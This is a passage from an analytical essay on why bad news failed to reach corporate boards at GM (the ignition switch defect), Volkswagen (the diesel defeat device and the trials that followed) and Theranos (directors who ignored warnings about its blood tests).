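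By then the board had begun to dismantle these arrangements. In November 2011 it gave the chief risk officer's duties to the general auditor, Brian Thelen, who kept his existing job. In August 2012 it abolished the Finance and Risk Committee and passed risk oversight to the audit committee. The shareholders complained that Thelen now had to audit himself. They also noted that the audit committee's charter did not require it to review how news of risks moved upward. Thelen continued to report, and he told the audit committee that directors would discuss about 30 top risks, 20 of them in that committee.

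While GM's board still had a risk committee, the company's outside lawyers warned three times of punitive damages over the Cobalt, and the directors heard about none of the warnings. It is therefore hard to blame the board's ignorance on the committee's later abolition. A committee can discuss only what people send it or it asks for, and GM's board seems to have asked for little about safety. The board rarely discussed the subject beyond periodic reviews of product quality, according to Deadline Detroit's *GM board seen as AWOL on vehicle safety issues*, which summarised reporting by *The New York Times*. The directors treated even the first recall, in February 2014, as routine. Theodore Solso, the board's chairman, later admitted that the board "should have known earlier".

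### Nods, salutes and the word "stall"

Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nods in agreement to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Employees also had a "GM salute", crossing their arms and pointing outwards at other people to show that the responsibility was someone else's. These habits can stop bad news without anybody hiding it, because after a nod everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem.

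Employees were also careful about what they put in writing. Steven Oakley, who handled dealers' complaints about GM's small cars, used the word "stall" in a draft bulletin to dealers. The word attracted regulators' attention, and GM's product investigators took it out, according to a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article reprinted by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The practice was not uniform, since GM's February 2005 notice to dealers did mention stalling. But when staff soften a document for regulators, they also soften it for their own executives and lawyers, who may later rely on it.

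Oakley told Valukas's team that he had been too afraid to insist on safety concerns about the Cobalt, because he had seen his predecessor "pushed out of the job for doing just that". The predecessor was Courtland Kelley, an inspector who found a sport-utility vehicle leaking fuel in 2001 and pressed for a recall. In June 2002 Kelley wrote a memo accusing GM of "violating the law". He testified that a manager then warned him about another employee who had derailed his own career by complaining about safety. Kelley agreed to tone the memo down. GM soon added 76,000 vehicles to the recall, but it also moved Kelley to a post that he claimed had no responsibilities. He sued in 2003. GM denied wrongdoing, and a court dismissed the case on procedural grounds.

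Kelley's complaints did help to get dangerous vehicles off the road, so GM's managers could act on bad news. But Oakley learned from the episode how much complaining had hurt Kelley. An employee who keeps quiet for that reason has recognised a danger and chosen not to press it, which is different from losing a report in a committee. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, Valukas called it "difficult to ascertain" how much of this to blame on GM's culture. If fear was the main cause, GM belongs partly with the companies where employees are afraid to tell their superiors that something is wrong.

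### Whether the inquiry spared senior management

The claim that GM's leaders did not know rests largely on Valukas's report, and he had a conflict of interest. Insurance Journal (2014) described Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, as GM's outside counsel. White (2014) argued in *Internal GM report shields top executives for cover-up of deadly car defects*, a World Socialist Web Site article, that the firm's long history of working for GM tainted him as an independent investigator. Senator Richard Blumenthal called his work "the best report money can buy" and said it absolved upper management.

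The Center for Auto Safety called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash". It said that Valukas had not interviewed anyone about the 2001 decision to use the weaker spring and had passed over the 2,004 claims of death and injury. In a letter to Valukas, it added that he had left out documents showing that GM's highest managers regarded stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). If that is right, the "customer convenience" label was not an honest mistake shared by everyone, and somebody senior could have corrected it.

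Valukas wrote that GM's routine reports of deaths and injuries were not the focus of his investigation. At the Senate hearing he first said his team had not asked about NHTSA's inquiries into deaths. He later corrected himself, saying the team had reviewed them, but only to learn why the recall had taken so long. He also said he had examined every chief executive and exempted no one. The report led GM to dismiss 15 employees, including a vice-president and a senior lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). McCaskill thought Millikin should have lost his job too, but she called the report "thorough and damning".

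Upton (2014), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Fred Upton*, said that the House committee's investigation matched the report's findings. This is some reassurance, though Upton spoke less than two weeks after GM released the report, and his committee already had a copy. GM was less committed to the findings than it first appeared. Barra told the senators that she accepted the report as factual, but McCaskill said that GM had refused to agree in bankruptcy court that it was. Millikin did not know why, but guessed that it had to do with the confidentiality of legal advice.

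The criticisms show that Valukas left important questions open, particularly about 2001, but not that Barra or Millikin knew about the switch before 2014. There is better evidence that senior people had reason to worry about GM's recalls in general. In October 2011 Barra, then head of product development, received emails saying that NHTSA was closer to concluding that GM should have recalled another 384,000 Saturn Ions over a steering problem. In July 2013 an NHTSA official wrote that people generally saw GM as "slow to communicate, slow to act", and the message reached some of GM's managers. Neither warning was about the ignition switch, but either could have led an executive to ask which other defects were waiting for a decision.

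### The settlement with federal prosecutors

In May 2014 GM admitted to NHTSA that it had failed to report the defect within the five working days required by law, and paid a $35 million penalty. In September 2015 it agreed with federal prosecutors in New York to forfeit $900 million. The prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, but deferred the case for three years on condition that GM kept to the agreement. They charged no individual employees.

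The prosecutors took a harsher view than Valukas, who had found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. By their account, some GM staff understood the danger from about the spring of 2012 and concealed it from NHTSA for nearly two years. That date fits the report that Eckert Seamans sent to GM's lawyers in April 2012. Those staff may not have told GM's directors either. The settlement counts against Valukas's finding on the cover-up but not against his account of an uninformed board, because the charges did not depend on what the chief executive or the board knew.

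## Targets that nobody may question, as at Volkswagen

Unlike GM's engineers, who only partly understood the fault they had classified as a customer convenience issue, Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what was wrong with their diesel cars, because they had written the software that hid it.

The argument for blaming the target begins with senior managers setting a goal that their staff cannot reach honestly. Staff who say so may lose their jobs, or see the project go to a colleague who promises to deliver. If they fake the result, the project goes ahead and their superiors are pleased. Nobody then has to lie to the board, because the company's ordinary paperwork shows that the goal has been met. The directors see certificates and sales figures, but no failed test to ask about. Each year of faked results also makes the truth more damaging to admit, which gives even people who had no part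 in the original decision a reason to keep quiet.

Much of the evidence comes from a statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to accept an outside monitor. Volkswagen agreed that the statement was true and promised not to contradict it in court, which makes it much firmer evidence than Benchmark's complaint about Uber. But prosecutors wrote it to convict the company. The "supervisors" it describes are all senior employees below the management board, so it neither implicates nor clears Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive from 2007 to 2015.

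### Why the engineers could not meet the limit

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. New US limits on them took full effect with model year 2007 cars. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams per mile, about a quarter of what the European Union allowed new diesel cars from 2009.

Selling diesel cars in the United States was an important goal for Volkswagen, and in 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre engine for that market. The managers in charge realised they could not build one that would both meet the US emissions limit and attract enough American buyers. In December 2015, Volkswagen similarly said that the engineers had found no legal way to meet the limit within their time and budget.

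A diesel engine burns fuel at a high temperature with plenty of spare air, so nitrogen oxides form easily. Engineers can feed some of the exhaust back into the engine to cool the burn, but this makes more soot, which clogs the particle filter. They can catch the gases in a trap, but the engine must regularly burn extra fuel to clean it. Or they can treat the exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, which needs its own tank and regular refills. Each method makes the car more expensive, less fuel-efficient, less reliable or less spacious.

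Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that developed a larger 3.0-litre engine, did use AdBlue, but its engineers reduced the dose whenever the car was not being tested. This allowed a smaller AdBlue tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services. For Audi, the limit was "impossible" at least partly because a lawful car would have had less room for luggage.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests of three diesel vehicles for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. Two were Volkswagens, with emissions up to about 40 times the limit. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The BMW shows that a carmaker could meet the limit if it spent enough, but it was bigger and more expensive, so it doesn't prove that Volkswagen could have sold a clean diesel at the price of a Jetta. Volkswagen's engineers couldn't meet the limit at the price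 and by the launch date they were given. Senior managers could have relaxed the price or the date, but only if somebody told them that the three targets couldn't all be met.

### How the car recognised a test

US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Because the pattern was published, Volkswagen's software could check whether the car was following it. If it was, the engine ran in a test mode, with its emissions controls working properly, and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a road mode that greatly weakened those controls, and emissions sometimes rose to 35 times the limit. US law calls software like this a "defeat device".

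Volkswagen borrowed the concept from Audi despite a warning from one of its own engineers. On 17 May 2006 the engineer told colleagues by email that Audi's software did nothing except beat the test, and that in its current form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, and that this was straining the exhaust system, which was not designed to run in that mode for long. If they were right, a Volkswagen that always met the legal emissions limit might have broken down early. That supports the engineers' judgement in 2006 that they could not meet the limit with the engine they had.

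They responded by making the deception more precise. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognised a test. The software also began to check the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers isn't steered. A senior manager approved this in April 2013, and Volkswagen added it to existing cars during maintenance. The company told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

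Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States. According to the *Diesel Issue* chapter of Volkswagen's 2017 annual report, around 11 million cars worldwide showed noticeable differences between test and road emissions. In the same chapter, the company maintained that the software was illegal only in the United States.

### The engineers who objected

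In autumn 2006 some lower-level engineers, with their bosses' support, took their concerns about the defeat device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting that November, he decided to go ahead with the device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The team argued about it again at a heated meeting in October 2007, and his successor also let the project continue.

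The bad news reached the manager responsible for delivering the engine at least twice, and both times it went no further. To pass it on, he would have had to tell the management board that one of its strategic goals could not be met. The engineers below him could complain without having to tell the board that.

As at GM, changes of personnel help show whether one person was to blame. Four people in turn led the brand's engine development between 2005 and 2015, and the US Department of Justice found that all four knew about the software and helped conceal it. The target explanation predicts this, because each inherited the same goal. But the pattern isn't conclusive, since each also inherited a growing crime, and confessing it would cost the company billions.

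The evidence that employees were afraid is more anecdotal. In September 2015 Bernd Osterloh, who led Volkswagen's works council, wrote to staff that the company needed a climate in which people told their superiors about problems and could argue with them. Bob Lutz, a former GM executive, recalled asking Ferdinand Piëch, who ran Volkswagen from 1993 to 2002, how his cars had such narrow gaps between body panels. Piëch replied that he had given the people responsible six weeks to get it right and had threatened to replace them all if they failed. That method can work well if the engineers can do what the boss demands, but it is dangerous if they can't, because it gives them no safe way to say so.

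Piëch is a more likely source of this culture than Winterkorn, whom many accounts blame. Piëch chaired the supervisory board from 2002 until April 2015, while Winterkorn took over in January 2007, after the November meeting. If Piëch created the fear, he also led the board that was supposed to catch its effects.

A simpler explanation is that the managers wanted to sell cars and thought they would get away with it. In November 2007 the second of the four heads of engine development emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel". He doesn't seem to have been very frightened. The plea agreement describes what the managers knew and did but contains little about what they feared, so it isn't enough to show how much of the concealment came from fear and how much from ambition.

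### Sixteen months of false answers

Volkswagen staff learned of the ICCT results in March 2014. A task force formed in the engine development department, and on 28 April it gave a manager responsible for product safety an estimate of the possible fines if regulators discovered the device. Several senior managers then decided to appear cooperative while hiding the cause. In October employees told the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference.

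Volkswagen said in its annual report that it had repeated the tests, confirmed the high emissions and offered to recalibrate the engines, a plan its product safety committee approved. It said it had no evidence that anyone had told the committee or the staff who prepared the 2014 accounts about a defeat device. According to the company, those staff believed that a fairly cheap repair would solve the problem. If this is accurate, the committee was in much the same position as GM's engineering committees, except that some of the people sending it information knew why emissions were high.

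The regulators kept asking more specific questions, and in summer 2015 they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. On 18 August senior managers approved a script telling staff to keep hiding the defeat device at another meeting in California. The next day an employee disobeyed and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September the head of engine development formally admitted the device to the Californian and federal regulators, but pretended that he had not known about it before. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September.

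The timing of the confession supports the view that the target drove the concealment. For years the lie had helped Volkswagen sell diesels in America, and the company confessed only after it stopped helping, when regulators refused to approve new cars without an explanation. Even then, the confession began only because one employee disobeyed, and the managers who wrote the script evidently thought they could win approval without confessing.

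Employees also destroyed evidence. In late August an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned to do the same. One senior manager obtained a hard drive containing his own and other managers' emails, and later asked his assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen recovered many of the files, but the lack of a document showing that somebody knew is still weaker evidence than usual that they didn't.

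### What Winterkorn knew

Volkswagen disclosed in March 2016 that staff had prepared a memo about the ICCT study for Winterkorn on 23 May 2014 and put it in his weekend mail, a large bundle of papers. The company said it had no record of whether he read it. According to German press reports, the memo included a warning that the authorities would probably look for a defeat device. From this he could have learned that outsiders might suspect a device, but not that there was one. In November 2014 he received another memo, which put the cost of dealing with the American diesel problem at about €20 million, a small sum for a company of Volkswagen's size.

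On 27 July 2015 employees briefed senior managers on the American problem. The plea agreement lists two heads of development as present but names nobody from the management board. Volkswagen said in 2016 that Winterkorn and Herbert Diess, who had just joined to run the Volkswagen brand, were present when staff discussed the issue alongside a regular meeting about product faults. The company said Winterkorn asked for further clarification, and that it was unclear whether those present understood that the software broke US law.

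American prosecutors took a much harsher view. In an indictment made public in May 2018, they alleged that employees told Winterkorn about the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he agreed to continue it. He has never stood trial in the United States. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* reports that he denied any criminal responsibility in the German court.

The supervisory board's position changed. On 23 September 2015, the day Winterkorn resigned, its executive committee said that he had not known about the manipulation. This was five days after the public notice, so the committee can't have investigated much. In March 2021 the full board concluded that he had breached his duty of care from 27 July 2015. Volkswagen said he had failed to find out promptly and fully why the software was there, and had failed to make sure that the American authorities got truthful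 and complete answers. The two positions are just about compatible, because the board accused him of negligence, not of knowing about the fraud.

The 2021 finding rested on an inquiry by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, which covered everyone who had served on the management board in the relevant period. Its lawyers reviewed about 1.6 million files and drew on more than 1,550 interviews and other questioning. The finding may be correct, but Volkswagen's supervisory board, which hired the firm, had a strong financial reason to prefer a finding of negligence to one of deliberate wrongdoing. Liability insurance for executives usually excludes breaches they commit knowingly, so a finding of negligence kept open a claim against Volkswagen's insurers, who later agreed to pay far more than Winterkorn did.

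Another law firm, Jones Day, had earlier gathered evidence for the US authorities, and the plea agreement draws partly on that evidence. Volkswagen never published a Jones Day report, so outsiders can read what prosecutors needed for a case against the company, but not everything the lawyers learned about its leaders.

According to Volkswagen, managers below the management board decided in late 2006 to install the software, and no board member knew about it for many years. Managers below the board could still be very senior, and one in the plea agreement oversaw about 10,000 employees. Volkswagen also accepts that some management board members gradually realised during summer 2015 that software had caused the high emissions. By then, at the latest, people whose job was to inform the supervisory board knew about the problem.

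### What the supervisory board was told

German law imposes a fairly demanding duty on managers to report to the supervisory board. Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act requires regular reports on the course of business, as well as reports on business policy and planning, profitability, and transactions that could significantly affect profits or liquidity. When managers tell the board's chair about another important event, the chair must tell the other members by their next meeting. The reports must be conscientious and faithful, and managers must normally deliver them as promptly as possible. An admission to two regulators that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for years would seem to be an important event by any ordinary reading.

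Yet Olaf Lies, a Lower Saxony minister who sat on the supervisory board, told the BBC later that September that the board's members had found out only shortly before the press did. He wanted to know why nobody had told them earlier. By his account, the regulators knew about the defeat device about two weeks before the directors did.

Volkswagen's defence is that its managers thought the matter was under control and expected recalls, repairs and fines on roughly the scale of earlier cases involving other carmakers. The largest American penalty of this kind had been $100 million, against Hyundai and Kia in 2014. In a statement Volkswagen published, the supervisory board's executive committee later said that the management board could rely on advice from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The firm had advised that the company would agree a solution with the authorities before announcing it jointly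 with them.

This is a reasonable argument about when to tell investors, which was the committee's subject. It is a much weaker reason for not telling the supervisory board, whose members must keep company information confidential. The defence also shows the main weakness of the reporting duty, which is that managers decide whether an event is important enough to report. Here they had reasons to think that it was not.

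Piëch gave a very different account. According to press reports in February 2017, he told investigators that he had heard in early 2015 about a serious problem with the American authorities and had asked Winterkorn, who reassured him. Piëch said he had warned several leading members of the supervisory board that March. They denied being warned, and Volkswagen said Jones Day had examined the claim and found no evidence for it.

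If Piëch was right, the supervisory board had a warning six months before the scandal and did not follow it up, so Volkswagen would be partly a case of directors failing to ask questions. But Piëch had a motive to embarrass his former colleagues, who had sided with Winterkorn when Piëch tried to force him out in April 2015. It is also odd that Piëch did not use such a damaging fact during that fight. His claim may be true, but it is too weak to rely on heavily.

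### The trials and settlements up to 2026

German courts have not yet settled who was responsible. In 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial lasting almost four years. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. One of those two was Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the former head of development for the Volkswagen brand and the most senior of the four. Appeals are pending.

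Winterkorn's trial began in September 2024 and stopped after a few days of hearings because he had an accident. The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reports that the court "provisionally terminated" the case on health grounds in July 2025, though it can resume if he recovers. The charges against him include market manipulation for failing to tell investors about the defeat device. Prosecutors filed that charge in 2019, and the court dropped it in January 2021 and revived it in December 2023, DW's *VW's Dieselgate* (2023) reported. Prosecutors had brought the same charge against Diess and against Hans Dieter Pötsch, who was finance chief in summer 2015 and became chair of the supervisory board that October. The court closed those two cases in 2020 in return for payments totalling €9 million.

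Four trials were running in Braunschweig at the end of November 2026. The last opened on 24 November against six former managers and employees, with hearings planned until December 2028, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors accuse the six of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. The newspaper also reported 34 separate proceedings over alleged false testimony. Future verdicts may therefore depend on witnesses whose honesty is in doubt.

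Volkswagen's claims against its former leaders are also unresolved. In a 2021 settlement, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, agreed to pay €4.1 million, and insurers agreed to pay about €270 million. Shareholders approved the settlements, as German law requires. But in September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice struck down the approval of the insurers' part because Volkswagen had not told shareholders beforehand that the deal freed most other executives from liability, Insurance Journal reported. The court sent the two personal settlements back to a lower court because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about the men's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025).

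Volkswagen tried again in 2026, when its shareholders approved a new settlement under which the insurers would pay about €278 million and confirmed the agreement with Winterkorn. *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that an investors' association, the SdK, is challenging both votes in a Hanover court, again arguing that shareholders did not get enough information. On 14 October 2026 the appeal court in Celle invalidated the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement. He was to pay €4.1 million towards damage of around €300 million, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

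## Directors who do not ask, as at Theranos

A member of Volkswagen's supervisory board complained that nobody had told the directors about the defeat device. But George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State who sat on the board of the blood-testing company Theranos, was warned. In 2014 his grandson, who had been working there, told him that the company's machines did not work, and Shultz didn't believe him.

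The other three explanations depend to some extent on a passive board. A chief executive's lie lasts only until somebody checks it, and a report stays lost in a committee only if no director asks what the committee is working on. A test arranged by the board itself would expose faked results. Directors who know little about a product can't easily tell a good answer from an evasive one, so they judge the answer by how much they trust the person giving it. If they trust the founder, they tend to treat a warning from anyone else as a misunderstanding and don't follow it up.

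Theranos fits this account better than the other three companies do. Its directors received several direct warnings, and they could have checked its blood test results cheaply by sending some of the same samples to another laboratory.

### What the machines could do

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19. She said its technology could run hundreds of tests on a drop or two of blood from a fingertip, whereas ordinary laboratories take larger samples from a vein. In September 2013 the company began offering tests through Walgreens pharmacies, and it came to offer more than 200.

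In *Order and Amended Opinion*, the appeal court's ruling on Holmes's conviction, Nguyen (2025) wrote that Theranos only ever ran twelve kinds of test on the Edison, the one device of its own that it used on patients' samples. Holmes had hoped a newer machine, the miniLab, would handle many more, but Theranos never used it to test patients.

According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2018), Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told engineers in July 2013, two months before the launch, to modify other manufacturers' analysers so that they could test blood from a fingertip. Theranos ran about 50 to 60 of its other tests on these modified machines. For the remaining 100 or more, it used the same standard equipment as its competitors or sent the samples to outside laboratories.

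The modified machines normally needed more blood than a fingertip provides, so Theranos diluted the samples, which made the results less accurate. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified that blood from a finger prick was also more likely to contain burst red cells, whose contents interfere with many measurements. Before the launch he told Holmes that the potassium, sodium and glucose results were unreliable, according to Dark Daily's *Former Theranos Lab Director and Staff Testify*. She replied that the laboratory could use conventional machines where necessary.

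Each day staff checked the Edison devices with samples whose correct values they already knew. Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, testified that about one check in four failed. Staff did not use a device on patients while it was failing, but Cheung reasoned that with so many failures, a device that had just passed wasn't trustworthy either. She also said that staff removed data points when checks failed, according to *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times* (Dunn, Thompson and colleagues, 2019).

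Some patients received frightening false results. A Theranos test indicated that Brittany Gould, who had already had three miscarriages, was losing a pregnancy that was in fact healthy. Another woman tested positive for HIV and then negative on two further tests. Sheri Ackert, who had survived breast cancer, had an oestrogen reading so high that a nurse warned her she might have a tumour. About a week later another laboratory found almost no oestrogen. A falsely normal result could be worse, because the patient may not seek a second test.

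Federal inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos eventually voided or corrected nearly a million test results, according to MedCity News' *Theranos board*. The company's own review found that every test it had reported from the Edison may have affected patients.

### What the juries decided

Prosecutors brought twelve fraud charges against Holmes and Balwani, and the court tried them separately. On 3 January 2022 a jury found Holmes guilty of conspiring to defraud investors and of wire fraud against three of them. It acquitted her of conspiring to defraud patients and of three counts of wire fraud involving patients. Prosecutors had dropped a fourth patient count during the trial. The jurors could not agree on three counts involving earlier investors.

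Prosecutors did not prove that Holmes had schemed to defraud patients, but her acquittals on those counts do not show that the patients' results were reliable. A second jury convicted Balwani, who oversaw the laboratory, on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

In February 2025, the appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions, their sentences and the repayment order. It agreed that former laboratory directors had sometimes given expert opinions without the usual vetting, but held that any error was harmless because the other evidence was strong. The court also refused Holmes a rehearing, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked the Trump administration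 to shorten her sentence, and the request was still pending in January 2026 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

None of the twelve counts accused Holmes of deceiving her board. In a 2020 letter, prosecutors had listed nine former directors as possible witnesses under a heading about false statements to the board, Dark Daily reported. But neither jury had to decide what she had told the directors or whether they should have believed it.

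### Who sat on the board

Shultz met Holmes in July 2011, for a ten-minute appointment that lasted two and a half hours, and joined the board that month. He told Parloff (2014), in *A singular board at Theranos*, that he admired her "purity of motivation". Three years later, nearly all the other outside directors had come to the company through him. They included Henry Kissinger, another former Secretary of State; William Perry, a former defence secretary; two former senators; Gary Roughead, a retired admiral; and James Mattis, a retired general.

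This way of recruiting directors probably made it harder for them to question Holmes, since doubting her also meant doubting the friend who had vouched for her. Shultz had a similar difficulty. His grandson Tyler recalled telling him that he seemed to feel obliged to stay on the board to protect the friends he had brought in.

Fortune (2015) counted twelve directors, including Holmes and Balwani. Six of them, whose average age was 80, had no medical or technological experience. No director had formal expertise in accounting, auditing or law. Theranos replied that its board included a well-known physician and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that it had a separate medical advisory board. Bill Frist, a former senator on the board, had been a heart-transplant surgeon, so the common criticism that the directors knew nothing about medicine is too strong. However,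 a surgeon uses laboratory results without necessarily knowing how a laboratory produces them.

An expert director who has staked his reputation and income on a founder may be no more sceptical than a director without relevant expertise. Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor on the Theranos board, was among Holmes's earliest supporters. Reed Kathrein, a lawyer who sued Theranos for investors, said that Robertson, of all people, would have known the right questions to ask. Yet Robertson still believed in the company when Kathrein questioned him under oath in May 2018, ABC7 News reported. Kathrein also said that Theranos paid Robertson more than any other employee.

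Holmes both ran the company and chaired its board. In 2013 Theranos created a new class of shares for her that carried 100 votes each instead of one, according to MedCity News. The SEC said they gave her "almost complete voting control". She kept that control until 2018, when she agreed to give it up in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting or denying its allegations.

### Warnings the directors received

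The first director known to have pressed Holmes hard was Avie Tevanian, who had led the software team behind Apple's Mac OS X. He joined the board in the company's early years. Holmes would prick her finger and put the blood in a machine, and sometimes she said a part had stopped working. Tevanian expected some of this from an unfinished product, but he said "it never got any better". He raised questions about the machine and the company's direction. Holmes began to ignore him, and eventually had another director, the investor Donald Lucas, ask him to resign, which he did.

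Tevanian's background was in software, not blood testing. He became suspicious because he kept watching the same machine fail, which any of the later directors could have done.

In *Theranos and the Tale of the Disappearing Board of Directors*, Wilson recounts two more episodes, relying on reporting by the journalists John Carreyrou and Rebecca Jarvis. In November 2006, Holmes showed faked results to a drug company. When Theranos's finance chief objected, she fired him, and no director seems to have asked why he had left.

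In March 2008 two senior employees brought the board's chair evidence that Holmes had misled the directors about the technology and about expected revenue. The directors decided to remove her as chief executive, but she persuaded them to change their minds. Less than two weeks later she fired both employees, and no director looked into the firings.

If this second-hand account is right, the board had enough evidence to dismiss Holmes five years before she received her extra votes. The directors could reasonably have given a 24-year-old founder another chance, but they had no good reason for failing to protect the people who had warned them. Shultz and his friends joined from 2011 onwards and may never have heard about this. The company had replaced most of its outside directors, and the new ones had to rely on what Holmes told them about herself.

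Tyler Shultz became a full-time Theranos employee in 2013. He said that only seven tests ran on the company's own devices while he was there and that many of them gave wrong results. He also found that the company was running its quality audits on commercial machines. He emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied that his comments were reckless and ignorant and that the only further email he wanted on the subject was an apology.

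Tyler resigned instead and went to see his grandfather the same day. By Tyler's account, George Shultz said the company was trying to persuade him that Tyler was stupid. George did not accept that, but he thought Tyler was wrong. Tyler told Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) that Holmes had assured George that Theranos went beyond every regulatory standard. George also said that Theranos devices were already in use in operating rooms and medical evacuation helicopters. Tyler replied that this was impossible because they barely worked in the company's own building.

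George Shultz had also seen some of the evidence himself. When he went for a Theranos test, staff drew blood from his arm with a needle, and according to Tyler they always had an excuse for not giving him a finger prick like everyone else.

Tyler later became a source for Carreyrou, who was investigating Theranos for *The Wall Street Journal*. When the company found out, George asked Tyler to sign a one-page document to settle the matter, then revealed that two Theranos lawyers were waiting elsewhere in the house. Tyler refused to sign. After Theranos had dissolved, George said publicly that Tyler had made him proud and that "the people in the field are closest to the issues". This makes Tyler's account more credible, since George could have disputed it instead.

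### What the directors said under oath

Partner Fund Management, which had invested about $96 million in Theranos, sued the company, and the fund's lawyers questioned several former directors in 2017. They asked George Shultz about allegations that Theranos was using existing technology instead of its own. He said he had assumed that Holmes's claims were true. "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me," he testified, according to Bloomberg. He also said he had nothing to look into because he hadn't known of a problem. But a director who asks only about problems he already knows of depends on other people to raise them, and Tyler had already raised this one.

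Roughead knew that Theranos sometimes used other companies' machines, but he learned only from the press how extensively it did so. Even then he did not go to Holmes and "ask her directly" whether her system worked. He said he lacked the information to tell whether the reports were true. His testimony is the best evidence for blaming the directors, because a national newspaper had by then published the allegation and he could have asked Holmes about it at the next board meeting.

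Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had learned about the devices from her and "had no other source of information on it". He had met her in about 2011, while he was commanding US forces in the Middle East, and he thought the device could help treat wounded soldiers. In 2013 he pushed for a side-by-side trial of the device and the equipment already on navy ships (Ordonez, 2021, *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*). The trial never took place, but Mattis joined the board that summer, invested $85,000 and received about $150,000 for serving on it.

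Mattis told the jury that the military never put the Edison on a medical evacuation helicopter. In 2014 he and Shultz sat on the same board, and Shultz believed the machines were already in use on those helicopters. If Shultz had asked him about it, Mattis could probably have told him or found out within days. Shultz would then have caught Holmes in a false statement without needing to understand blood testing.

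IMD's *Theranos founder fooled investors with the promise to revolutionize healthcare* offers the psychological explanation that groups talk about what their members already know and avoid what they don't. Applying this to Theranos is speculative, but it fits a board of diplomats and military officers that seems to have discussed the laboratory very little.

The directors were not equally to blame. Mattis and others were surprised in 2015 to learn about the commercial machines, which suggests that Holmes had misled them, by lying or by omission. But Theranos pointed out that none of the three directors questioned in the Partner Fund case had said they were misled. The company was then defending itself against a fraud claim, so it wanted the directors to seem well informed. The directors may also have been reluctant to say they had been fooled.

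### Whether questions would have worked

A sceptical director could have started by asking how many of the tests Theranos offered had been run on the Edison in the past month. The truthful answer would have been twelve at most. Holmes might have lied, but the laboratory's records would have shown it, and directors of a Delaware company like Theranos can inspect its records for purposes related to their duties.

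A director could also have sent blood from the same people to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory, as Ackert's doctor did when her result looked wrong. The director would have needed to use the names of ordinary patients, because Theranos could have handled a director's sample differently. Theranos took blood from George Shultz's vein, and if it then ran his sample on a standard machine, his results would have matched the ordinary laboratory's.

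The director could also have talked to Rosendorff without Holmes or Balwani present. Rosendorff was so worried that he forwarded work emails to his private account and asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's licence. He left in November 2014, and a director who called him afterwards might have learned a great deal.

One objection is that other people did ask questions, and Holmes deceived them. Walgreens executives visited in the summer of 2013 and gave blood from their fingers in a room containing Theranos devices. According to the SEC, staff secretly ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines. Holmes also showed the visitors rows of miniLabs in the clinical laboratory, which had never used one to test a patient. When the top lawyer at a grocery chain asked about a rumour of technical problems, Holmes and Balwani said there were none. Fortune (2016) reported that Partner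 Fund examined the company for two months before investing.

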